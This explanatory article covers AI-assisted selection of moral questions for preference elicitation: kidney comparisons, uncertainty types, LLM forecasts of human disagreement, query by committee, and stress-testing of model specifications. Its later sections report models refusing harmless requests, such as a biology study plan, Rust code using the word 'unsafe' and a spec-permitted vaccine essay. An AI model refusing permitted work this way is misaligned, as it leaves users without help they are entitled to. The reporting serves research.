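# Using AI to choose which moral questions to put to people

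## What it means for a moral question to be uncertain

Moral preference elicitation asks people to make moral choices and uses their answers to build a mathematical model of how they judge. Researchers use it when a computer system will affect people's lives, for example to decide which patient a hospital's software should favour when organs are scarce, or whom a self-driving car should protect when it cannot avoid a crash. The usual question is a pairwise comparison, which shows two cases and asks which one to favour. People can answer only a limited number of these carefully, so somebody has to choose which ones to ask. AI systems can make much of that choice by searching for the cases where people's answers are hardest to predict or differ most.

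Even in small problems, people can answer only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, described kidney patients by five features with four to six possible values each, which yields 5,760,000 possible comparisons. They gave 82 volunteers 60 comparisons a day for ten days. Only 29 finished all 600, which is about one in ten thousand of the possible comparisons. Every further feature multiplies the number, which is why Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose asking only about the conflicts that reveal most about how people weigh features. When scenarios are written in free text, their possible number has no limit. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three language models write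 more than 410,000 requests in which two values conflict, far more than any panel of volunteers could read.

### A kidney for patient A or patient B

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical comparison in which two patients need the one available kidney and the participant has to choose between them.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
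|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 1 |

The standard way to model the choice is a utility function, a rule that gives each patient a score; the person picks the patient with the higher one. Despite the name, as Keswani and colleagues point out, this does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, since a person who marks patients down for past misbehaviour also has a utility function in this sense. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum of the features. Patient A then wins whenever

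3 × (weight of a dependent) + 4 × (weight of a year's waiting) > 20 × (weight of a weekly work hour).

Both patients would gain the same number of years of life, so under this model the answer gives no information about how much the person cares about years gained. Dependents and waiting time both favour A, so the answer also cannot show how much weight the person gives to each. Another pair of patients would test other weights, so the choice of pair matters when only a few hundred answers can be collected.

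### Five kinds of uncertainty

A moral question can be uncertain in at least five senses, and a system that searches for questions that are uncertain in one sense will not reliably find those that are uncertain in the others.

Division is the spread of answers between people. In one pair that Boerstler and colleagues used, patient A had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B had no dependents, had waited three years and would gain twice as many years of life. The patients also differed in weight and expected work hours. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time and B 47.1%. Most of this division came from disagreement between people with fairly steady views, not from individuals changing their answers. The same people saw the pair up to twenty times over two weeks, and the average participant gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. If everyone had chosen at random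 each time, that figure would have been near 60%.

A person is undecided when they lack a settled answer, which they may show by saying so or by answering differently when asked again. On contested pairs, some of Boerstler's participants chose the same patient every time, while others split their choices evenly, the lowest stability possible. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 participants 15 comparisons each between potential kidney recipients, with the option to flip a coin instead of choosing. Participants took that option in 275 of 930 answers. A separate group of 60 had to choose a patient, and 83% of their choices went to the one the majority favoured. Forced choices can therefore show broad agreement even when people are often undecided.

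McElfresh and colleagues tested whether a coin flip simply means "these two are equal" and rejected that reading. In the group that had no coin, the majority's favourite got 83% of the vote. In the group that had one, the favourite gets 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient and 89% if flips are left out, so neither count matches. People may decline to choose because the patients look too alike, because both or neither seem deserving enough, or because each patient is better in some respect. The last reason fits the kidney comparison above, where B can work more and A has more people to look after.

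Prediction uncertainty is how widely a model's probabilities spread over the answers that a person or a population might give. A model may have no better forecast than 50–50 on patients A and B for a participant who has answered nothing yet, even if that participant has spent years caring for a parent and would pick A without hesitation. More data would remove that uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, uses the standard term epistemic uncertainty for the kind that comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as information comes in. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, as with a fair coin, and remains however much data arrives. A contested kidney pair involves both. A survey of a thousand people can establish that a population divides 53 to 47, but the best forecast for the next stranger is still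 a 53% chance of the majority answer until the model has data on that stranger.

A model's confidence may also fall as people disagree more, yet be almost unrelated to the size of the model's own errors. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5's confidence had a correlation of −.44 with the spread of human answers and −.02 with the size of the model's error.

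Disagreement between models is different again, because models that each show little doubt can still disagree. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more, as most people did, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. Asking any one of these models repeatedly would hardly have revealed the disagreement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on 2,939 everyday conflicts from an online forum. Four models repeated their own verdicts exactly in 86.6% to 96.1% of cases, but any two models agreed in only 63% to 77%. Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to people's moral views, such as their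 makers' training choices, so their disagreements need not match human ones.

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes it from uncertainty about the facts of a case. A physician who cannot tell which of two drugs will cure her patient and which will kill him is uncertain about a fact. Someone who knows everything about patients A and B, but still wonders whether having dependents ought to give anyone a stronger claim to a kidney, is morally uncertain. Suppose that every person questioned chooses A and every model predicts this. Division and prediction uncertainty are then close to zero, but the moral question is as open as before. Some people may have chosen A because of the three dependents and others because of the five years of waiting, and they would disagree if B had waited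 longer. An even split does not prove that a question is morally open either, since half the respondents may have misunderstood it.

No survey of moral opinion can establish by itself what is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make this point about their own surveys, which measure what people think should count in deciding who receives a kidney. Almost all their participants considered time on the waiting list relevant, but they disagreed about whether having dependents should matter. Such results bear on moral uncertainty only if we add a premise, such as that the considered judgments of informed and impartial people are evidence of what is right.

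### When the model is sure and people are split

A selection rule most often has to combine two of the five, a model's confidence and the division between people. In the table below, a model is "sure" when it puts nearly all its probability on one patient, whether or not people would choose that patient.

| | People agree | People are split |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sure** | A few answers check that the model and the people favour the same patient | Answers reveal a division that the model's output hides |
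| **Model unsure** | A few answers settle the matter and improve the model's later forecasts | Many answers measure the division and show who stands where |

The cells differ in purpose and in how many respondents they need. Where people agree, ten or twenty respondents will usually make that clear. Measuring a near-even split takes more. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and halving it takes 400. Extra respondents give a better estimate of the split and enough people on each side to study, but they don't bring a split population any closer to agreement.

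A cautious designer might select only cases where the model is unsure and there are signs that people disagree, since two warnings are less likely than one to be a false alarm. That rule covers the lower right cell but never reaches the upper right one. How many divisive cases it misses depends on how closely the two signals are correlated. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate comparisons divide people, that the model is unsure about 100 of the 1,000, and that its confidence is unrelated to whether people are divided. The rule will then find about 20 of the 200.

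The assumption of no relation is plausible. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was −0.04. The model gave one sarcastic comment about women a 0.96 probability of being toxic, though only 40% of raters had called it toxic. Five repeated runs gave almost identical probabilities, so rerunning the model would not have exposed the problem. The result may not carry over to organ allocation, which is a very different subject from toxicity, and Yadav deliberately included many contested comments in the sample. It also does not hold for every model. The confidence of Perspective, Google's specialist toxicity classifier, did follow the raters' disagreement.

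But the kidney evidence supports the same conclusion. Across 14 comparisons, Dickerson and colleagues found that 17.31% of human answers went against the more common choice, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for eight language models. The models rarely chose a coin flip when offered one. On contested trade-offs, most models often strongly favoured the patient whom most people did not choose. Russo, Nozza and colleagues, in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and likewise found that the models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed.

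The upper right cell is therefore the main concern in practice. A hospital that sent a committee only the cases its software was unsure about would miss the cases in that cell. Finding them requires a signal other than the model's own confidence. The simplest way to get one is to put a random sample of questions to people, whatever the model predicts. Another is to check for disagreement with a second model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that, on questions with known answers, disagreement between models identifies errors that a single model made confidently. A kidney comparison has no known answer, so disagreement between models there is only a reason to ask people.

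### From one question to the next

A researcher or a language model first assembles candidate questions, and a rule picks one. A person answers, the program refits its model to all the answers so far, and the rule picks again, until the person reaches the question limit. Suppose a participant gives the kidney to patient A. This answer supports sets of weights that satisfy the inequality above, but it does not show whether the dependents or the waiting time decided the choice. A good next question gives both patients the same waiting time and changes nothing else. If the participant now chooses B, the difference in waiting time decided the first choice; if they still choose A, the dependents were enough on their own. Because each answer affects which question the person sees next, this loop can also influence the views it is supposed to measure.

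Active learning, a branch of machine learning, uses earlier answers to choose the next question, picking the one whose answer should improve the model most. This reduces the number of questions needed. Experimental philosophy, which studies philosophical judgments by experiment, changes one feature of a case at a time to learn why the case divides people. For instance, an experiment might vary life expectancy while keeping age and health fixed. Deliberative surveys question a sample of people after they have received information and discussed the issue, because a first answer may rest on ignorance. The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued in 1976 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

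## Predicting which moral questions divide people

A researcher who has a thousand candidate scenarios but can afford to test only fifty would like to know in advance which ones will divide respondents. A language model can predict this for every scenario, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher asks for the prediction.

### Three ways to ask

The common method is to ask the model the moral question itself hundreds of times, with the model's randomness setting (its "temperature") high enough for the answers to vary, and to treat the answers as if they came from hundreds of people. In the kidney comparison between patients A and B, if the model picks A in 350 of 500 runs, the forecast is that 70% of people will pick A. A second method is to ask the model to estimate the standard deviation of people's answers, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average.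 This suits rating scales better than a choice between two patients. The third method is to ask the model what share of people would choose each option.

The standard deviation can miss a division that shows up in the shares of people choosing each rating. Suppose people rate an action from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). If half of them answer −2 and half answer 2, the standard deviation is 2. It is also 2 if equal numbers choose each whole number from −3 to 3. Only the shares show that the first population has two opposed camps and the second doesn't. However, weaker models can produce a standard deviation more easily than a full set of shares, because it is a single number.

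### The test on 144 scenarios

Dillion and colleagues compared these methods in June 2026. They recruited 727 US adults, representative of the country by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate short moral scenarios on the scale from −4 to 4. Half of the 144 scenarios came from earlier psychology research. The other half were rewritten versions that changed the harm or help involved, the vulnerability of the person affected or the intention behind the act, so that they were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. For repeated sampling, each model rated each scenario 500 times, while the direct methods used one request per scenario.

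The table below gives two measures of how far the forecasts were from the human answers. "Share misplaced" is the fraction of answers that would have to move to a different point on the scale to turn the forecast into the real distribution. "Distance" is the average number of scale points the answers would have to move. In the second row, the forecast is a bell-shaped distribution that the program built from the model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

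| Method | Share misplaced, four models | Distance, four models | Share misplaced, GPT-5 | Distance, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling of the model's own answer | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Estimated mean and standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Estimated share for each option | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Repeated sampling did worst for GPT-5 on both measures, and worst on average by share misplaced. This is because a model tends to give nearly the same rating every time, even at a high temperature, so its 500 answers fall on one or two points of the scale while the human answers cover much of it. The randomness in a model's output comes from how it picks words and is unrelated to the variety of values in a population.

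The estimated shares look slightly worse than repeated sampling when distance is averaged over all four models, but two of the models account for this. GPT-3.5's shares were poor (a distance of 1.61), and Qwen's were worse (1.92) and usable for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. A researcher with a small or old model is therefore better off asking for the mean and standard deviation, while one with a model at least as strong as GPT-5 can ask for the shares.

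The prompt for repeated sampling asked for the model's own moral rating, not a guess at somebody else's, which may have made the comparison unfair. Dillion and colleagues also ran an international test in which the prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, and repeated sampling still did worst. GPT-4.1 misplaced 52% of the answers with repeated sampling and 13% when it estimated the shares directly.

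### How well the forecasts rank questions

To pick out divisive questions, a researcher only needs forecasts that rank the questions in roughly the right order, not the exact distribution of answers to each one. The relevant figure is the correlation, across scenarios, between the predicted and actual spread of answers. Dillion and colleagues report it for the three GPT models, along with several related correlations.

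| Correlation between | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated and actual standard deviation of human ratings | .53 | .35 | .32 |
| Predicted variation on a 1–7 scale and actual standard deviation | .49 | .41 | .44 |
| Model's confidence in its own rating and actual standard deviation | −.44 | −.32 | −.22 |
| Model's confidence in its own rating and size of its error | −.02 | .20 | −.21 |
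| Predicted and actual confusion about the wording | .81 | .46 | .31 |

A correlation of .53 means that GPT-5's estimates account for about 28% of the variation in how much people disagreed (.53 squared). Two other figures are more useful for ranking questions, and both assume that predicted and actual disagreement follow roughly bell-shaped distributions. If two scenarios are picked at random, the one with the higher forecast will be the more divisive about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a researcher selects the 200 of 1,000 scenarios with the highest forecasts, about 90 will be among the 200 that divide people most, compared with 40 in a random draw. Using the forecast therefore more than doubles the number found, but still misses over half of the most divisive scenarios.

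These figures could be too low or too high. The human standard deviations are estimated from a sample, and the sampling noise lowers the correlation a little. But the 144 scenarios vary widely in how contested they are, and the correlation would probably be lower for a researcher whose candidates are all hard dilemmas, since those vary less.

GPT-5's confidence is a slightly weaker signal of division than its direct estimate. By the same arithmetic, a list based on confidence, with its correlation of −.44, would include about 80 of the 200. But confidence is not a reliable signal across models and subjects. In Yadav's test on toxic comments, a list based on the model's uncertainty would have been scarcely better than a random one. A researcher who asks the model directly about people is at least asking for what they want to know.

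GPT-5's confidence also does not indicate where its estimates for the average person are wrong, and GPT-4o-mini's estimates were slightly further off when it was more confident. GPT-5's forecasts of the shares did fit better on scenarios where it was more confident (correlations between −.33 and −.40, depending on the measure of fit), but that may be because scenarios where people agree are easier to forecast.

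### Weaker results across countries

The international test used 38 questions on family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys at least 1,000 adults in each participating country. Dillion and colleagues used results from 32 countries, published after the two models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were trained. Asking a model directly for the distribution of answers again gave much better predictions than sampling its answers repeatedly. Predictions of the average answer were much weaker than before. GPT-4.1's estimates of each country's average correlated at .60 with the real averages, while even GPT-3.5 reached .93 on the American scenarios. The questions and most of the models also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to geography alone.

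The published correlations for division in this part use the models' confidence, not their estimates of spread, so none is directly comparable to the .53. Llama's confidence tracked disagreement about as well as GPT-5's had in the United States, with a correlation of −.41 across pairs of question and country. GPT-4.1's correlation was only −.15. When the researchers pooled all countries to see which questions divided people worldwide, GPT-4.1's correlation was .03, which is useless for ranking questions.

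Accuracy also varied by country. With the best method for each country, GPT-4.1's forecasts were off by 0.32 scale points in South Africa and 0.58 in Japan. A search that relies on such forecasts will work better in some populations than others, and researchers need some local answers to find out which. The prompt should at least name the population, since a question that divides people in one country may be settled in another.

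Dillion and colleagues also gave Llama the sex, age, education, religion and other details of 500 real participants per country and asked it to answer as each of them. This worked better than repeatedly asking the question without those details, but worse than asking directly for the share of people who would give each answer. Individual answers were hard to predict this way, with a correlation of .28 between the simulated person's answer and the real one. A model may therefore be able to predict that a question will divide a population without being able to predict who will be on which side.

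### Confusion as a false sign of division

People also give scattered answers when they can't make sense of the question. In 2025, Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that models' ratings then matched people's less well. They took this as evidence that models cannot stand in for human participants. Some of the new sentences were very odd, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." Dillion and colleagues asked people how confusing each scenario was, and the reworded set averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. The standard deviation of people's moral ratings also rose, from 1.30 to 1.66.

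An algorithm that looks for spread would rank the kitten scenario near the top. Researchers would then spend survey money on a sentence that nobody understands, and the results would look like deep moral disagreement. Across all 204 scenarios (the 144 and the 60 from the earlier study), confusion and spread had a correlation of .38. Confusion therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in spread, which is enough to distort the top of a ranking. A model's low confidence can't separate disagreement from confusing wording either, because GPT-5's confidence was lower in both cases.

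GPT-5 can do much of the filtering itself. Its predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario had a correlation of .81 with their actual ratings, much better than its predictions of division. A sensible procedure is to ask for both predictions, rewrite any scenario with a high confusion score, and then rank the scenarios by predicted division. Rewriting is better than discarding, since an important dilemma can be badly worded. The .81 may somewhat overstate how well this works on ordinary drafts, because 30 of the 204 scenarios came from the oddly reworded set, where mistakes such as rescuing a tree from a kitten are easy to flag. Ambiguities such as an unclear "they" or a missing fact about who consented are harder to spot, so a handful of people should still read the scenarios before the survey goes out.

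### Models' own answers hide division

The results so far are fairly encouraging. A separate group of studies looks much less encouraging because it examines models' own answers to the dilemmas.

In their kidney experiments, Dickerson and colleagues put 14 comparisons to each model 60 times. At the default temperature, GPT-4o chose the same patient in every run on 13 of the 14. At double that temperature, it still chose the same patient in all ten runs on 12 of them. On two comparisons, it always chose one patient at the default temperature and always chose the other at the higher one. A user who had tried only one setting would have seen perfect consistency on those two comparisons and might have thought the matter was settled.

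People who could flip a coin did so at a fairly even rate across the comparisons. The models rarely did, even when the researchers replaced the coin with other wordings, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. After training, the models flipped coins regularly, but more than 60% of their flips fell on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. A model's coin flips are thus a poor guide to where people hesitate, even after training. A forecast of division doesn't identify these cases either, since it concerns differences between people and not one person's hesitation.

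Russo and colleagues found that models' verdicts match people's less closely when people are more divided. Their dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others judge whether they behaved acceptably. For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given, about 32 on average, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points where people split almost evenly. On an exactly even split, a 34-point gap would mean that the model's verdicts divided about 84 to 16. Giving the models the age and gender of typical commenters did not reduce the gap. Forum commenters are not a representative sample, but the comparison still shows that the models' verdicts are more uniform than the commenters' on dilemmas that divide the commenters.

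Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including the more recent GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took their dilemmas from an early survey of models' moral beliefs by Scherrer and colleagues (2023), which found that models then were often close to 50–50 on ambiguous cases. Each dilemma is a choice between breaking a common moral rule, such as by killing a gang leader to save hostages, and keeping to it. Sauter and Schirmer put each dilemma to each model 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options. Newer models from most developers were more decisive than older ones and more likely to keep to the rule.

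To compare this with people, they measured boundary mass, the proportion of dilemmas on which the share choosing the rule-breaking action is near one half (here, between 30% and 70%). They surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas. The human boundary mass was 0.60, so people were fairly evenly divided on 12 of the 20. For the GPT and Claude 4.5 models it was at most 0.20, or four dilemmas. The human figure is rough because each participant saw only one of four versions of each dilemma, which leaves about 33 answers per version and a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on each share. Most participants were also young Europeans. Even so, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

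Two less decisive models, the small, older Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, did not solve the problem. Their boundary mass was close to the human figure, but they matched the human verdict (for the rule, against it or divided) on only 30% to 35% of the dilemmas, and their answers were spread out on different dilemmas from the ones that divided people.

A model can agree with the majority on most moral questions and still fail to predict which ones divide people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of moral judgments, about as often as the annotators agreed among themselves. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% on such a test, but its answers would show no division.

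### Describing disagreement and displaying it

The two groups of findings are compatible. A model can give the same verdict on a dilemma every time and still have learned a good deal from its training text about how people argue over it, just as a pollster with firm political views can still forecast a close election. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training on human preferences makes models decisive by penalising noncommittal answers. That would explain why the verdicts have become firmer, and it need not erase what the model has learned about other people's views.

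*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers to World Values Survey questions with the percentages the same model wrote when asked to describe a group's opinions. The prompt named the group in both cases. The written percentages were much closer to the real distribution, while the answer probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two options. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one the model itself would have given. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar result on nine tasks from behavioural science, where general-purpose models were better at stating a distribution than at simulating one. Models built specifically to imitate human behaviour tended to show the reverse. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second when simulating people one at a time and last when stating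 the distribution. So the advice to ask a model for the distribution applies to ordinary chat models, but not to every model.

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the written percentages were flatter than the human distributions, so they exaggerated disagreement. This does little harm to a ranking if the exaggeration is about the same for every question. But it matters if someone reads a forecast of 55 to 45 as evidence that the public is split, or uses it to decide how many people to survey.

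A model that predicts evenly spread answers can also score better than it deserves. OLMo-3.1-32B appeared to match opinion in Mongolia better than in almost any of the other 65 countries and regions, although it had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's. A model that predicted an even spread for every question would fit a divided population well but couldn't identify which questions divide it. Anyone choosing a model for this job should therefore give more weight to whether its predicted spread rises and falls with the real spread from question to question, which the .53 measures, than to how closely its forecasts fit on average.

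Stronger models may forecast division better. The correlation between estimated and actual spread rose from .32 for GPT-3.5 to .53 for GPT-5, an August 2025 model that has since been overtaken. But better reasoning may not necessarily help. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason through rewards for answers a program can check were worse at capturing disagreement, particularly on items where the human labels varied most. Longer reasoning didn't help. This kind of training rewards reaching a single correct answer that can be checked, and a divisive question doesn't have one.

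The kidney experiments, the Reddit study and the survey of 20 dilemmas all collected the models' own verdicts, but none asked the models to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer. This gap would be easy to fill because the human answers already exist. Asking current models for those percentages would show whether they can predict disagreement on the same dilemmas where their own verdicts don't show it.

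## Finding unsettled cases from disagreement between models

One model's verdict can hide disagreement among people, so a researcher can ask several models and look for cases where their verdicts differ. Machine-learning researchers call this query by committee. Several predictors answer the same questions, and a human answers the ones on which they differ most.

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced the method in 1992 for predictors that all fit the same data. For instance, a participant's choice to give patient A the kidney fits both a set of weights that stresses dependents and one that stresses waiting time. Asking the participant about a pair of patients for which the two sets predict opposite choices will rule one set out. Language models from different companies were not fitted to the participant's answers, so no answer can rule one of them out. Their disagreement only suggests that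 a question may be hard, and researchers have to test how reliable a sign it is.

The method works well for sorting text. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models from six companies sort 6,595 remarks by mathematics tutors into 30 categories. They measured disagreement on each remark by vote entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a given category and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all six agree and 1 when all six choose differently. Two education experts labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained their choices, which took each of them about three hours. Another model then used the explanations to rewrite the sorting instructions. The six models' pooled accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.9%. It was 57.8% with instructions that the experts themselves had revised over six months. All the new methods that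 He and colleagues compared relied on disputed remarks, so the experiment does not show how much labelling 120 random remarks would have helped.

### How Zhang and colleagues searched for value conflicts

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues published the largest search of this kind for conflicts between values. They wanted to find weak points in model specifications, the documents in which developers state how their models should behave. They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that earlier researchers had extracted from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs at random. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that no answer could satisfy without giving up some of one value for the other.

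Many of these first requests were mild, so the researchers had the models write two more versions of each, in which the user already leaned towards one value or the other. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete texts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

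Twelve models then answered the requests in their own words: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Models give inconsistent numbers when asked to score such answers directly, so Zhang and colleagues did the scoring in two stages. Claude 4 Opus first described seven possible ways of answering each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each of the twelve answers to the closest description. Every answer received two scores, one for each value. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the disagreement score.

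Suppose four models reply to a father who asks for a letter that persuades his adult daughter to give her brother a kidney and leaves out the risks of surgery. The two values in conflict are family loyalty and informed consent.

| Model | Reply | Family loyalty | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes the letter as asked | 5 | 0 |
| B | Writes it but adds the risks | 4 | 4 |
| C | Adds the risks and tells her she may refuse | 4 | 5 |
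| D | Writes a short note suggesting she talk to the transplant team | 3 | 5 |

The loyalty scores average 4, with a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71. The consent scores average 3.5. Their squared distances from that average are 12.25, 0.25, 2.25 and 2.25, which have a mean of 4.25, so the standard deviation is √4.25, or 2.06. The disagreement score is therefore 2.06. Averaging the two standard deviations would give only 1.38, even though the models differ sharply on whether the daughter should learn the risks.

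Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, so this scenario would qualify. An evenly split panel scores 1.5 when its halves are three points apart, for example when half the models strongly favour a value and half are neutral. In a small panel, one unusual model can be enough to reach the threshold. Without model A, the score in the example would fall to 0.47. If eleven models in a panel of twelve agree, the score reaches 1.5 only when they are at one end of the scale and the twelfth is at the other.

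A list ranked by disagreement alone would contain many near-copies of the same dilemma. To avoid this, the researchers converted each scenario into coordinates that place similar texts close together. Their program then repeatedly added the scenario farthest from those already chosen, with distances weighted by disagreement. It therefore tended to keep whichever of several similar scenarios divided the models most, and it also kept unusual scenarios. This left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement across the twelve models and 26,295 with high disagreement among the five from OpenAI.

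### What the disagreement predicted

To see whether these scenarios exposed faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models' answers against the one OpenAI publishes. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. An answer counted as a failure if they found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

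| | Random scenarios | High disagreement, all twelve models | High disagreement, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When the researchers sorted scenarios by how much the five OpenAI models disagreed, the share on which all five failed to comply with OpenAI's specification rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. If a rule is clear, at least one of several very different answers should satisfy it, so when none does, the rules may conflict. For example, the specification required models to assume that users mean well but also to withhold dangerous information. A request for such information that could come from a legitimate researcher may therefore have no fully compliant answer.

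In 77% of the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models, some complied with the specification and others did not, which may only mean that some models followed a clear rule better than others. Where all five complied but answered very differently, the specification may be too vague. For instance, all five refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items for self-defence, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

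The judges also disagreed with each other. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%. The finding that failures rise with disagreement between the models is therefore better established than any single percentage. The judges often differed because they read the specification differently. For example, one user asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established theories.

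Zhang and colleagues did not ask people whether the scenarios were morally hard, and some clearly were not. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology because a safety filter blocked the topic. Some larger models refused to write harmless code in the programming language Rust because the request used the technical term "unsafe". The models disagreed in both cases, but few people would see a dilemma in either. A researcher choosing moral questions to put to the public would have to remove such cases first.

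### When models agree and people do not

Query by committee cannot find a problem when every model gives the same answer. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues counted this as a breach of the specification, which required models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. The case scored low on disagreement, so a search for high scores would have missed it.

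Models from different companies may also agree more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, published in August 2026, three frontier models judged 500 short moral cases. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average (kappa 0.815), compared with 88.1% for pairs of human annotators (kappa 0.755), so the models disagreed about a quarter less often. The difference is modest, but it would probably have been larger with a more varied group of people. Each case had three annotators, drawn from a pool of five with similar Central European backgrounds.

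In one of the cases, a seller says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. Every annotator found this reasonable and all three frontier models found it unreasonable, so a committee of the three would have recorded no disagreement. The models' reasons clustered even more than their verdicts. On everyday cases, the principles that two frontier models cited overlapped by an average of 0.69, where 1 means identical lists. The average was 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model.

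Models can also disagree about cases on which people agree. In *Who Owns That?* (2026), people and models divided points between rival claimants in 42 ownership disputes. The models reached a single shared view in 28 disputes, and the people did so in 18. In a dispute over a shared tent, one group of people gave the original buyer 51 points and another gave 100, while the models gave around 70. In another dispute, people agreed on giving all 100 points to the later finder of an object, but the models split into one group around 40 and another around 70. Searching for disagreement between models would have missed the division over the tent and flagged the second case, which people considered settled.

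*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) offers some evidence against a bias shared by all models. Five models from different developers rated how far moral concerns such as care and purity featured in 20 stories. Their ratings varied, and the median was close to the average human rating. But the researchers deliberately chose many stories on which the models disagreed, which explains some of the variation. A shared bias would show most clearly in stories on which all the models agree.

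The choice of models for the panel matters too. A study by He and colleagues found much more variation between models from different companies than between models from the same one. Giving a model the profile of a particular expert to imitate added little. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar clustering. Among the models with a clear preference on ambiguous dilemmas, the commercial ones agreed with one another, and so did the open ones. A panel of five models from one company may therefore provide far fewer than five separate opinions.

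### How answer options and training can remove the signal

How much a committee disagrees also depends on which answers its members are allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. The models gave a neutral answer in 48% to 100% of cases. When the researchers offered the same options on dilemmas, some small Mistral models were neutral almost every time, while Llama models still mostly chose one side.

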